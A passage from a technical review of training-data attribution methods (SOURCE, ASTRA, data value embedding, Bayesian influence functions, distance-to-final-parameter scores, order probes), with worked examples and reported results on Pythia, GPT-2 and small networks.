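Part of this gain may come from damping. Bae and colleagues ran influence functions with almost no damping (a constant of 10⁻⁸), so the influence-function multiplier can reach 100 million in the flattest directions. SOURCE's multiplier on this task stays below 192 in each segment. A classical influence function with the damping from the SOURCE derivation would have been a stricter baseline, because it would have separated the benefit of sensible damping from that of following the trajectory.

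Bae and colleagues also tested whether the methods could find the training examples that a prediction depends on. For each of 100 correctly classified test examples, they deleted the training examples with the highest scores, retrained the model with three seeds and checked whether it now misclassified the test example. Deleting the examples chosen by SOURCE caused more misclassifications than deleting those chosen by the other methods, even on CIFAR-10, where SOURCE's correlation was weaker.

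The top-ranked examples also look plausible. One of the BERT tasks is to decide whether a statement follows from a passage. One query pairs the statement "Bacteria is winning the war against antibiotics" with a passage that supports it. The training example that SOURCE ranked as most harmful for this query pairs the same statement with a different passage and has the opposite label.

### Short runs and data in sequence

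SOURCE's advantage was larger when training stopped early. Bae and colleagues corrupted 30 percent of the targets in a concrete-strength dataset and relabeled 30 percent of the FashionMNIST images, then trained for three epochs. SOURCE still scored highest on both tasks, but influence functions scored below TracIn, which they had beaten in the earlier tests.

A simpler experiment with linear and logistic regression shows more clearly that convergence is responsible, because these models don't have multiple minima that could confound the comparison. After three epochs, SOURCE with a single segment scored higher than influence functions for every subset size, but the gap narrowed as training continued. When Bae and colleagues replaced SGD with a solver that finds the exact optimum, influence functions were highly accurate, even at predicting the effect of removing a single example.

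They then trained models on two datasets in sequence. They trained one network for 20 epochs on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 epochs on digits rotated by 30 degrees. They trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then on art paintings. The queries came from the second dataset, and the task was to predict the effect of removing examples from the first.

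SOURCE treats the stages as two segments and uses only the term for the first:

removal effect ≈ (1/N₁) · ∇L(q, θₘ)ᵀ S₂ r₁

N₁ is the size of the first dataset, and S₂ describes how much of the first stage's effect remains after the second stage. In steep directions of the second stage's loss, training erases nearly all of that effect, so early examples affect the final model mainly through flat directions. Influence functions and TRAK have no equivalent of S₂, and Bae and colleagues applied them to the two datasets pooled together. SOURCE did well against them on both tasks. Across the short and sequential experiments, SOURCE with one run usually outscored the other methods with ten. These results are good evidence against pooling, but the comparison did not include influence-function formulas built for two stages.

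### A more accurate inverse

EK-FAC has a fixed error that more computation doesn't remove, because its assumptions are wrong for real networks. ASTRA, an algorithm by Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, uses EK-FAC as a starting point and corrects it iteratively. Each iteration multiplies the current answer by the Gauss–Newton Hessian of a random batch, without the EK-FAC assumptions, and compares the result with the vector it should have produced. It then uses EK-FAC to turn the difference into a correction. Their experiments used 200 or 300 iterations.

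To apply ASTRA to SOURCE, they replace r with the damped approximation

r ≈ (H + I/(ηK))⁻¹ g

and solve for it in each segment. They still compute S with EK-FAC, since they found no evidence that a more accurate S improved the scores. The extra cost is a few hundred iterations per segment for each query, on top of the EK-FAC statistics that SOURCE needs anyway.

The correction raised the linear datamodeling score of single-run SOURCE in most of the settings tested, which included regression, image classification and GPT-2. The benefit was greatest for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. EK-FAC needs extra assumptions for convolutional layers, including that gradients at different positions in an image are uncorrelated. With ten runs on that task, the same correction raised the score of influence functions from about 0.25 to 0.6. EK-FAC therefore probably explains much of the original SOURCE's poor performance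 there, and more of it than the division into segments does.

ASTRA improved influence functions too, so the benefit of a better inverse is not evidence for dividing training into segments. But a related experiment shows why the treatment of flat directions matters. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues restricted influence scores on MNIST and FashionMNIST to directions above various levels of curvature and found that leaving out the flatter ones substantially lowered the scores. The length of training affects SOURCE's estimate most in these flatter directions.

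### When gradients change within a segment

The assumption of a constant average gradient is weakest early in training, when a model changes fastest. The earlier one-parameter model shows what can go wrong. It starts at 0 and trains on the numbers 2 and 6, this time with both in every batch and a learning rate of 0.1. After 20 steps, θ is 3.514. A run without the 2 reaches 3.849, so the true shift is +0.335.

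| Estimate | Predicted shift |
|---|---|
| Classical formula at the final parameters | +0.757 |
| SOURCE, one segment | +0.105 |
| SOURCE, two segments | +0.275 |
| SOURCE, four segments | +0.312 |

The gradient on the 2 starts at −2, reaches zero when θ passes 2 and ends at about 1.5. A single segment averages these values to 0.24, which weights early and late gradients equally even though most of the early gradients' effect has decayed by the end. Shorter segments average the early and late gradients separately. The model is deliberately extreme because its whole run is the fast early phase, yet four segments still come within 7 percent of the true value.

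In real networks, the same kind of averaging error modestly reduced accuracy. Bae and colleagues found that using several segments usually scored higher than using one. On FashionMNIST, the variant with averaged parameters scored 0.04 lower than the full version. However, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues saw no meaningful difference between averaging parameters and sampling checkpoints in the few settings they tried.

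S₂ and S₃ also shrink errors from the first segment in steep directions. The errors persist in flat directions, which is a bigger concern when the question is about early data, as in the two-stage experiments.

Pretraining a large language model from scratch would be a harder test. Bae and colleagues warn that the gradients and Hessian may change drastically during such a run, and their own language-model experiments started from pretrained models. They suggest using more segments, which takes more computation, and placing the boundaries where the gradients or the Hessian change most. They left that to future work and divided their single-dataset runs into equal thirds. Adding segments reduces only the error from averaging. SOURCE still extrapolates from an infinitesimal change in an example's weight to its complete removal, and Deng and colleagues find that the learning rate and the length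 of the run govern the error inherent in first-order trajectory methods.

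## Scoring each example by when it was seen: data value embedding

SOURCE averages over the steps within a segment, so it can't distinguish one occurrence of an example from another. SGD-influence can, but it needs a new backward pass through the training run for every query. Wang and colleagues, who studied removing an example from a single batch, developed a method called data value embedding that scores every occurrence using one backward pass for all queries.

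### One vector per occurrence

In the SGD-influence formula, only the query's gradient depends on the query. The other factors form a vector that depends on the training run alone:

e = (ηₛ/B) · (I − ηₘ₋₁Hₘ₋₁) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) ∇L(z, θₛ)

This is the data value embedding for the occurrence of z at step s. It estimates how far the final parameters would have shifted if the run had skipped z at that step. The estimated removal effect is its inner product with the query's gradient:

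removal effect ≈ ∇L(q, θₘ)ᵀ e

An example used in three epochs has three embeddings. Once the embeddings are on disk, a new query needs only one gradient, plus one inner product per occurrence. Wang and colleagues suggest data marketplaces as an application, because buyers and sellers would need valuations on demand.

Embeddings are harder to compute than the scores for a single query. There is no query gradient to send backward through the run, so each example's own gradient has to pass through all the later steps. Wang and colleagues make this practical by approximating the Hessian, which lets them summarize those steps in a single matrix.

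### The backward recursion

The approximation replaces the Hessian of each batch with an average of gradient outer products:

H ≈ (1/B) Σ g gᵀ

Here g is the gradient of one example in the batch, and the sum runs over the whole batch. Multiplying g gᵀ by a vector u gives g times the inner product of g and u, so each example in the batch affects only the part of u that lies along its own gradient. The algorithm then runs as follows, with the batch averaging that Deng and colleagues use in their restatement:

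1. During training, save the learning rate at every step and the gradient g of each example in the batch.
2. After training, set a matrix M to zero and start at the last step.
3. For each example in that step's batch, compute the embedding e = (η/B)(g − Mg).
4. Add e gᵀ to M for each example in the batch.
5. Go back one step and return to line 3, until no steps remain.

M summarizes the effect of later training. Under the approximation, I − M equals the product of the factors I − ηH for all later steps, so Mg is the part of an example's effect that those steps erase. At the last step, M is zero and the embedding is the example's contribution to the final update. Line 4 works because going back one step multiplies the product by one more factor, which subtracts the sum of e gᵀ from the product.

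As an example, take a model with two parameters, batches of one and a learning rate of 0.1. Steps 1 and 3 use two copies of the same passage, which for simplicity have the same gradient, and step 2 uses an unrelated passage. The recursion starts at step 3:

| Step | Gradient g | Erased part, Mg | Embedding e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.1) |
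| 1 | (2, 0) | (0.8, 0) | (0.12, 0) |

For a query with gradient (1, 0), the first copy has an estimated removal effect of 0.12 and the second has 0.2. The second copy reduces the first one's effect by 40 percent, while the unrelated passage doesn't reduce it at all. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early document about quantum computing, which loses influence if many similar documents follow it but keeps most of its influence if it remains one of the few on the subject.

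### When outer products can replace the Hessian

Wang and colleagues justify the replacement when the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers and language models. The Hessian of one example's loss is g gᵀ plus a term that contains the second derivative of the predicted probability. They drop this term because they assume the probability is nearly linear in the parameters.

For a single example, the dropped term can be most of the Hessian. Suppose a logistic model has one parameter, θ = 2, and gives the correct label a probability of 0.88. The squared gradient is 0.014, but the true second derivative is 0.105. The approximation is much better on average. The squared gradient is 0.776 when the other label is correct, so if that happens in 12 percent of such cases, the average squared gradient is also 0.105.

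The method therefore works best with large batches and a model whose probabilities match the actual frequencies. A language model on its first pass through varied text comes closer to this match than a small network that has memorized its training set. Like SOURCE, the method can't represent an example's effect on the parameters growing during later training.

### Time and storage

With full gradients, M would have a row and a column for every parameter, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ entries for a model with 410 million parameters. Wang and colleagues reduce this number in two ways.

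First, the method compresses the gradients with random projections. Ordinary backpropagation computes the two parts of a layer's gradient, the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. The method multiplies each part by a small random matrix and combines the results, so it never forms the full gradient. Random projections roughly preserve the inner products that the recursion needs. Second, the method ignores interactions between layers and gives each layer its own M. In the language-model experiments, each layer's gradient is compressed to 1,024 numbers, so each M has about a million entries.

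In the table, T is the number of steps, B the batch size, p the number of parameters, k the length of a compressed gradient and L the number of layers.

| | Direct unrolling | Data value embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | T × p, for the parameters at every step | T × B × k, for the compressed vectors |
| Work before any query arrives | None | T × B × k²/L |
| Work per query | A backward pass, proportional to T × B × p | One gradient and T × B inner products of length k |

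The embeddings for 1 percent of the Pile, a large public text collection, took up 171 gigabytes for Pythia-410M, an open language model. The same space would hold the model's full parameters from only about 100 training steps.

Wang and colleagues compared data value embedding with LoGra, an efficient version of influence functions that also uses random projections. Both needed about the same disk space, but data value embedding processed 668 examples per second and LoGra processed 42, because LoGra has to recompute every training gradient at the final parameters. The embedding step used 0.84 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 63.6 for LoGra. These advantages depend on recording the gradients during training, which used 64.6 gigabytes. For a run that saved only checkpoints, Wang and colleagues propose treating each interval between checkpoints as a single update, which loses the order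 of the examples within it.

Data value embedding also has a parallel version, which divides the training run into segments and processes them simultaneously. Each segment produces embeddings for the checkpoint at its end, along with a matrix that summarizes how the segment's training steps change the effects of earlier segments on the model. Multiplying a segment's embeddings by the matrices of all later segments gives the embeddings for the final model. The intermediate results also show how an example's influence changes as training continues.

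### Tests against actual removal

To test the scores, Wang and colleagues trained a small network on a tenth of MNIST with plain SGD. They picked 100 images at random and retrained without each one in turn, keeping the batch order the same. They did this once removing the image only from the last epoch and once removing it from every epoch. The embeddings' ranking correlated strongly with the true effects after both 3 and 10 epochs, while influence functions showed almost no correlation after 10. For a small convolutional network after 10 epochs, the rank correlation was 0.82 for removal from the last epoch and 0.68 for removal from all epochs.

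Removing an example from the last epoch is the easiest case for the method because few training steps follow. Deng and colleagues found that errors build up as an effect passes through more steps, so the scores for early occurrences are the least reliable. Removing an example from all epochs includes these early occurrences. The method also handles this case by adding up the separate embeddings, and Shi and colleagues showed that such sums miss the interaction between repeated occurrences.

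Wang and colleagues also prove that the error from linearizing the run stays below a fixed bound, regardless of the number of steps. They assume that curvature falls during training and that longer runs use smaller learning rates. With those learning rates, the sum over all steps stays below a constant, so extra steps hardly move the model any further. The bound is therefore of little use to a developer who trains for longer at the usual learning rate.

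Wang and colleagues ran another test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them with wrong labels. Training on the 20 percent of images with the highest scores gave 39.1 percent accuracy, compared with 35.0 percent for a random choice and 32.0 percent for influence functions. With 80 percent of the images, accuracy was 60.4 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for a random choice and 58.0 percent for influence functions. The method was less impressive at finding the wrong labels. It scored 0.667, where chance is 0.5, compared with 0.654 for influence functions and 0.760 for a nearest-neighbor method.

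The MNIST tests used full gradients and plain SGD, whereas the language-model experiments used compressed gradients and AdamW. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they use SGD as a stand-in for Adam. This is a substantial weakness, because Deng and colleagues measured rank correlations of only 0.37 to 0.48 between the SGD-based scores and the effects of actually removing data for GPT-2 trained with AdamW.

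### Influence from the first step to the last

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M from scratch on 1 percent of the Pile, in batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The learning rate rose to a maximum of 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps (the warmup), then fell along a cosine curve. For each batch, they averaged the examples' influence on the final model's loss on held-out Pile text and divided the result by that step's learning rate.

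The resulting curve has three phases. Influence is very high for a brief period at the start, while the loss falls quickly. It then drops, stays low for a long period, and gradually rises again for later batches. Wang and colleagues found the same phases when they trained GPT-2 from scratch on 1 percent of the Pile and on three epochs of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The late rise in influence is less general than the first three runs suggest. When Wang and colleagues continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile, influence did not rise at the end. It did rise when they continued training on WikiText-103 instead. They attribute this rise to overfitting, because the model went through that small dataset three times.

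They explain the phases by the size of the gradients, which are large during the first 2,000 steps and then shrink quickly. The first examples therefore change the parameters a lot, and the small gradients that follow imply low curvature, which erases less of that change. Later steps still remove much of these examples' influence, but what remains is larger than the influence of later examples. In the basin, gradients have settled to a similar size, so an example's influence depends mainly on how many steps follow it. Examples from early in the basin are followed by more steps and lose more of their influence.

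A test with a repeated passage illustrates this loss. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on WikiText-103 for three epochs and used an exact copy of a training passage about a military video game as the query. After the second and third epochs, that passage scored highest. After the first epoch, a different passage, about the history of war, scored highest. The original had occurred in the basin, and later training had erased much of its influence.

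The explanation for the early peak is less secure. AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so large early gradients don't produce correspondingly large steps. The runs also capped the overall size of the gradient, which the formula doesn't include. Both differences probably make the SGD-based scores overstate the effect of the first examples. The explanation is also partly built into the method, which computes curvature from the gradients and so necessarily estimates less erasure when they are small.

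### Overwriting and small updates

An occurrence can have little influence because later training overwrote its effect, or because a low learning rate or a small gradient made its effect small in the first place. Dividing by the learning rate removes part of the second cause from the curve. Here are two occurrences with invented numbers and equal gradients:

| Occurrence | Learning rate | Share that survives | Relative effect | Effect divided by learning rate |
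|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-run | 0.0003 | 10% | 0.00003 | 0.1 |
| Near the end | 0.00003 | 100% | 0.00003 | 1 |

Removing either one would change the final model equally, but the late one appears ten times as influential after the division. This matters for the Pythia curve because the learning rate is low in both of its high phases. If the warmup is linear, the learning rate at step 100 is 5 percent of its maximum. If the cosine curve ends at zero, the learning rate is about 2 percent of its maximum nine-tenths of the way through the decay. The actual removal effects in both phases are therefore much smaller, relative to the basin, than they appear on the curve, and might even be smaller than those in the basin.

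The two causes also call for different remedies. A developer can counter overwriting by moving important data later in training or repeating it, but moving data into a period with a low learning rate may have little effect.

Other experiments provide evidence for both causes without using embeddings. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measures a finished model's loss on each of its training batches, in the order it saw them. The loss is higher on batches the model has forgotten, about the same as on text it has never seen. This is direct evidence of overwriting, but it measures how well the model retains a batch rather than how much the batch helped on other text.

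*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tests runs that introduce a new type of data partway through. The final loss on that data was lowest when the learning rate stayed high for most of the time the model trained on it and fell only near the end. Data introduced late evidently needs large enough updates to have its full effect.

A measure that keeps the learning rate produces a very different curve. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, score an example by how much its update reduces the squared distance to the final parameters. Over Pythia-1.4B's 143,000 training steps, the average score started low, peaked around step 40,000 and declined toward the end. The share of examples that moved the model away from its final parameters was at most about 1 percent for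 most of the first 70,000 steps, then rose to between 8 and 10 percent near the end.

The two curves are compatible because they measure different things. Nishida and colleagues don't discount an update for what later steps undo, and their scores tend to shrink late in training because little distance remains. They also found no simple relationship between the learning rate and the scores, so the learning-rate schedule alone doesn't explain their curve. Neither curve shows what happens to individual examples. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026) predict in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that an example's influence can change sign or peak sharply while a model learns a new ability.

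### Selecting data only at the start and end

Wang and colleagues used the three phases to reduce the computation needed to choose data during training. Their selection procedure, adapted from earlier work, draws twice as many examples as a batch needs, compares each one's gradient with that of a small validation batch, and trains on the half whose gradients align best. Each step that uses the procedure requires extra forward and backward passes. The procedure doesn't use the embeddings, so the experiment tests only whether the curve identifies the right time to select data.

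They trained Pythia-410M on the Pile with selection at every step, with selection only in certain phases, and with random batches throughout. Selecting only during the brief early phase gave about half the improvement over random batches that selecting at every step did. Selecting during the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 gave 96 percent of it. This supports the idea that selection matters less in the basin, and the test used the actual learning-rate schedule, without the division that complicates the influence curve.

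The size of the saving is less clear. Wang and colleagues report that selecting data only in the two phases, and skipping selection between steps 2,000 and 20,000, reduced the extra computation by a factor of more than five. If each selection step takes the same amount of computation, the run must have been shorter than 22,500 steps. But they also say that the early phase, which ends at step 2,000, lasts less than 4 percent of training, which would make the run longer than 50,000 steps. In a run of 50,000 steps, skipping selection between the two phases would save only 36 percent of the extra computation.

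## How influence changes as a model learns in stages

The influence curve from data value embeddings averages over whole batches, so it can't show whether a particular example helps at one point in training and hurts at another. Lee and colleagues predicted that such reversals happen when a model moves from one kind of solution to another, and tested this by measuring influence at many checkpoints of the same run.

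### Competing solutions

The prediction comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same function. The theory treats learning as Bayesian, replacing a single θ with a probability distribution over parameters, the posterior, which changes as the number of training examples n grows. In a classical statistical model, the posterior narrows around one best setting, but in a singular model, most of it can lie near one solution and then move to a very different one.

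The share of the posterior near a solution is roughly proportional to e^(−F), where

F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the average loss at that solution, and λ measures the solution's complexity. The loss term grows faster with more data than the complexity term, so a simple but inaccurate solution can dominate when data are scarce, and a complex, accurate one can replace it as data increase.

The change can be abrupt. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.50 and λ = 10, and a complex one has L = 0.45 and λ = 40. The formula gives odds of about 250 to 1 for the simple solution at 5,000 examples, and about the same odds for the complex one at 5,250.

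Real networks train by gradient descent, and Lee and colleagues name the link between the two processes as the main theoretical gap in their work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives another explanation for sudden progress. Gradient descent can slow down near a saddle point, where the gradient is close to zero but the loss still falls in some direction, and then move quickly to the next saddle point.

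### Influence as a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, developed the measure that Lee and colleagues use. Suppose the weight of an example z in the training loss rises by a small amount ε. Before rescaling, this multiplies the posterior probability of each parameter setting by about 1 − εL(z, θ), so settings with a low loss on z gain probability. If the query's loss is also low at those settings, its average falls. Removing the example has the opposite effect, which gives

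removal effect ≈ Cov(L(z, θ), L(q, θ))

If the two losses tend to rise and fall together across the posterior, their covariance is positive and the example helps. Lee and colleagues use the opposite sign.

Both of their predictions follow from this formula. Suppose a share p of the posterior lies near a new solution and the rest near an old one. The covariance then splits into three parts:

(1 − p) · C_old + p · C_new + p(1 − p) · d_z · d_q

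C_old and C_new are the covariances near each solution, and d_z and d_q are the differences in average loss between the solutions, for the example and the query. With invented values of C_old = 0.01, C_new = −0.02, d_z = −0.6 and d_q = −0.4, the total changes as follows:

| Share near the new solution | Covariance near each solution, averaged | Contribution of the difference between them | Total |
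|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.045 | 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| 0.75 | −0.0125 | 0.045 | 0.0325 |
| 1 | −0.020 | 0 | −0.020 |

Influence peaks halfway through the transition and ends with the opposite sign. The peak is highest for examples whose losses differ most between the two solutions, so it could help identify the data involved in a transition. If the new solution lowers one loss and raises the other, the last term of the formula is negative and can make the example look harmful during the transition.

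A sign change alone isn't evidence of a transition, though. In the earlier two-number model, trained for two epochs, skipping the first use of the 2 lowers the final parameter and skipping the second raises it, even though the loss has only one minimum.

### What the covariance leaves out

Sampling from the full posterior of a neural network is infeasible, so Kreer and colleagues sample near a checkpoint. Their algorithm starts at the saved parameters and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the training loss, pulls the parameters back toward the checkpoint and adds random noise. It records the losses along the way and computes their covariance. For Pythia-14M, Lee and colleagues did four runs of 200 steps from each checkpoint.

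If the checkpoint is at a minimum and the loss around it is roughly quadratic, the leading term of the covariance is

∇L(q, θ)ᵀ (H + γI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where γ is the strength of the pull and H is the Hessian of the summed training loss. This is a damped influence function. The method is therefore close to a stationary approximation repeated at each checkpoint, although it also captures some curvature that the classical formula misses.

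The covariance at step 1,000 estimates how the model at that step would respond to a different weighting of the data. The estimate doesn't involve the learning rate, the batch order or the remaining steps, so it differs from the effect of removing an occurrence. Skipping an example at step 1,000 changes one update, and later training may amplify or erase that change before the run ends. The covariance also gives a score to an example that the run hasn't used yet, which Lee and colleagues interpret as the effect of introducing it.

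Staying near the checkpoint also weakens the connection to the theory. The predicted peak requires samples from both solutions, and a chain that stays close to one may never reach the other.

Kreer and colleagues tested the measure against retraining. On CIFAR-10, it had about the same linear datamodeling score as influence functions with EK-FAC. On a fine-tuned Pythia-14M it scored lower, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling from language models. Lee and colleagues used the same small model for much of their language-model work, so the exact values in that work are less certain than the broad trends.

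### A network that learns a hierarchy

Lee and colleagues first studied a model simple enough to analyze mathematically. The data are eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Each has 15 features that reflect a hierarchy, which separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then individual species. A two-layer linear network learns to produce each object's features, with all eight objects in every batch. It learns the broadest distinction first and the finest last.

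The researchers tracked the dog's influence on the other objects by computing the covariance at each checkpoint, by deriving a formula from the network's known learning dynamics, and by training the network without the dog and comparing losses throughout the run. All three methods showed similar patterns. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, training on the dog helped it learn the sparrow. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog hindered learning the sparrow. This harm peaked around the time the network's internal representations of mammals and birds split.

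Lee and colleagues chose the sampler settings that agreed best with retraining, which partly explains why the two methods match. The sign change doesn't depend on this choice, because retraining shows it directly. Damped influence functions also show similar changes, and the mathematical formula comes from the dynamics of gradient descent and uses no posterior. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that influence changes than it is that singular learning theory explains the change.

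Another experiment removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. Removing it around epoch 3,000 did the most damage to learning the cat, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier.

These results measure the loss during each 100-epoch window, not at the end of training. If this model were trained to convergence, the final effect would be close to zero. Each object has its own input, so a converged network fits the other seven perfectly whether or not it was trained on the dog. An example can therefore strongly influence how a model develops but have almost no effect on the final model.

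### Repeated patterns in language models

For language models, Lee and colleagues grouped tokens by their role in the text, such as opening brackets, closing brackets, parts of words and repeated patterns. They then averaged the correlation between losses for each pair of groups, leaving out pairs of identical tokens.

Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but soon began to harm each other as the model learned to tell them apart. Influence between repeated patterns began to change around step 128, strengthened for about 30,000 steps and then appeared to decline. Lee and colleagues note that this matches earlier findings about when Pythia models develop induction heads, which are parts of the network that continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they raise the probability of B after the next A.

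The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the transition in detail, so the researchers trained another Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. They measured influence on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. The correlation between repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply, although the sequences had no tokens in common. The heads' induction scores, which measure how strongly the heads continue repetitions, began to rise just before this.

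An average can rise sharply even when no single part of the network changes abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites controlled experiments in which many heads developed gradually and their combined effect produced a sudden transition.

In the most direct test, Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps and quadrupled the loss weight of repeated patterns during a single 500-step window, which differed between runs. Every run used the same initial parameters and data order.

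| Window with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Before about step 2,000 | Delayed them or prevented stable ones |
| Steps 2,000 to 2,500 | Little change in when they formed |
| Steps 4,000 to 4,500 and 5,000 to 5,500 | Formed them sooner, as early as step 5,000 instead of about 7,000 |

The covariance in the unmodified run predicted this order. Extra weight sped up learning when influence between repeated patterns was rising quickly. The experiment shows that timing matters, but all the runs share one starting point and one data order. It also measured how a mechanism developed rather than the final model's loss on a query.

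Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used influence functions to find the training samples that most affected induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Deleting up to 10 percent of the samples, chosen for their high influence, slowed the heads' development, and repeating them sped it up, but both sets of models eventually reached similar induction scores. The scores still rose when the researchers masked the gradients of a random 95 percent of samples. In these experiments, the selected data mostly affected how soon the heads formed.

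Chen and colleagues found high-influence samples spread evenly over the steps they studied. This doesn't contradict the timing experiment, because an influence function scores a sample by its content, regardless of when the model trained on it. In shuffled data, the high scores should therefore be spread evenly even if timing matters a great deal.

### Which text moves a model toward its final parameters

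Nishida and colleagues looked for changes across the whole of pretraining without choosing a query. If θ* is the final parameter vector and Δ is the update at step k, their score for the update is

‖θ* − θₖ‖² − ‖θ* − θₖ₊₁‖² = 2Δᵀ(θ* − θₖ) − ‖Δ‖²

One way to measure influence is to score each training step by how much it reduces the squared distance to the final parameters, then divide that score among the examples in the batch according to each one's part in the update. The score depends on how far the parameters are from their final values. A step of length 1 straight toward the final parameters scores 19 from a distance of 10, but only 1 from a distance of 1.

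They applied the measure to 18 Pythia runs, each with 154 checkpoints. The runs covered six model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and included repeats that varied the initial parameters and the data order. To compare subjects fairly, they sampled 100 training examples from each of 26 subject areas in each interval between checkpoints.

In Pythia-1.4B, science and computing texts made up a large share of the lowest-scoring 5 percent of examples during the first half of training. Later, their share of this group fell and literature's rose, while science and computing texts became more common among the highest-scoring examples. Difficult text mattered most in the middle of training, when the hardest fifth of examples rose from about 20 to 25 percent of the total normalized score and the easiest fifth fell from about 20 to 15 percent.

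The shift from literature to science varied with model size. Among the lowest-scoring examples, models with at least 410 million parameters showed similar changes, but in the two smallest models the share of science and computing rose toward the end of training. The highest-scoring examples did not shift in the same direction across all six sizes. Repeats with different seeds mostly agreed, apart from one run in which training had failed.

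Nishida and colleagues also checked how much error comes from using checkpoints instead of every training step. In Pythia-70M, the checkpoint-based scores had a rank correlation with the exact scores of 0.59 for an early interval, 0.81 for a middle one and 0.95 for a late one, so the early results are the least certain. Like data value embedding, the method assumes the optimizer is SGD, although the models were trained with an adaptive optimizer.

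The rankings also depend on the choice of endpoint. Replacing the final parameters, from step 143,000, with those from step 140,000 barely changed the rankings, but using those from step 70,000 produced an average correlation of −0.17 with the original rankings. Part of this reversal is unavoidable, because three of the five intervals compared come after step 70,000, when training was moving away from the parameters at that step.

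A high score doesn't mean that an example improved the model's predictions. When the researchers used TracIn to score the same examples by their effect on particular subjects, the results varied by subject and did not consistently show the shift toward science. Their finding somewhat supports the common practice of adding more mathematics and code late in pretraining, but they didn't test that practice by training models on different mixtures.

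### Recovering the training order from activations

A finished model can also retain traces of the order of its training data. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in sequence, for five epochs each. The data were questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, with every name replaced by a random alias so that the model couldn't rely on facts from earlier training. The datasets differed only in which people they covered.

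After training, the researchers asked the model about each alias, using a question it hadn't seen, and recorded its activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. They averaged the activations for each of the six datasets and projected the averages onto a plane. The averages lay roughly on a straight line, in the order the model had trained on the datasets.

They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to tell which of two datasets an alias came from. They tested the probes only on aliases that the probes hadn't seen:

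| Test | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| First dataset against last | Over 90% |
| The same, with more natural aliases and wording | About 80% |
| First against last, after 30 more epochs on all six datasets mixed | About 63% |
| Stage in which a specific training question appeared | About 60% |
| All six datasets mixed from the start | 50% |
| Model without fine-tuning | 50% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 50% |

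Two further experiments show that the trace reflects both recency and the amount of training. Training again on one of the earlier datasets moved that dataset's average to the most recent end of the line, and training on a dataset for 15 epochs instead of five moved its average further in that direction. Recency alone can't explain the trace, since some of it survived 30 epochs in which the model saw all the datasets equally often.

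The researchers also tested whether the probes were just detecting larger activations or greater confidence. They matched the two groups on six activation statistics and, separately, on seven output statistics. At most token positions, this matching reduced accuracy no more than discarding the same amount of data at random. The finding also held for Qwen2.5 models and for a larger Llama model that they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

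Krasheninnikov and colleagues controlled the order of the training data, so these experiments are good evidence that order affects the finished model. A stationary approximation assumes that order has no effect, and therefore leaves out a real one.

But probe accuracy doesn't measure influence, which is how much the output would change if the training data changed. A probe might identify the first dataset perfectly even if swapping it with the last would leave every answer the same. An early example might also have a large effect on a query even if a probe couldn't tell when it appeared in training. Measuring the influence of order would require training with the datasets in a different order and comparing the answers.

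Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that a model can use the trace. They trained a model on two datasets in sequence, then fine-tuned it to report which dataset an alias came from. It was 79.8 percent accurate on aliases left out of that fine-tuning. They don't claim that models use this information without such training.

### No single most influential period

The strongest evidence that influence depends on the training stage comes from experiments that changed the data at different times. Removing the dog or adding weight to repeated patterns helped in some periods and hurt in others. The other measurements are consistent with this, but they disagree about which period is most influential, and there is little reason to expect them to agree. Influence between repeated patterns peaked around step 30,000 of the Pythia run, scores for movement toward the final parameters peaked around step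 40,000 in Pythia-1.4B, and the curve from data value embeddings was highest at the start and end.

A claim about when data matters therefore has to specify the query and whether the effect is on the model at that moment or at the end of training. An influence score at an intermediate checkpoint is not enough to establish an effect on the final model, because later updates can still reverse it. Lee and colleagues point out that when trajectory methods add up contributions over a whole run, an example that helped early and hurt later can get a total near zero. That total may be correct for the final model, but only separate scores for each occurrence would show that the example had mattered during training.

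## Differentiating exactly through a training run: REPLAY

SOURCE and data value embedding both approximate the curvature of the loss, and neither handles Adam's running averages exactly. The alternative is to differentiate the whole training run as a single function. The result is a metagradient, the gradient of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training, such as the learning rate or the pixels of a training image.

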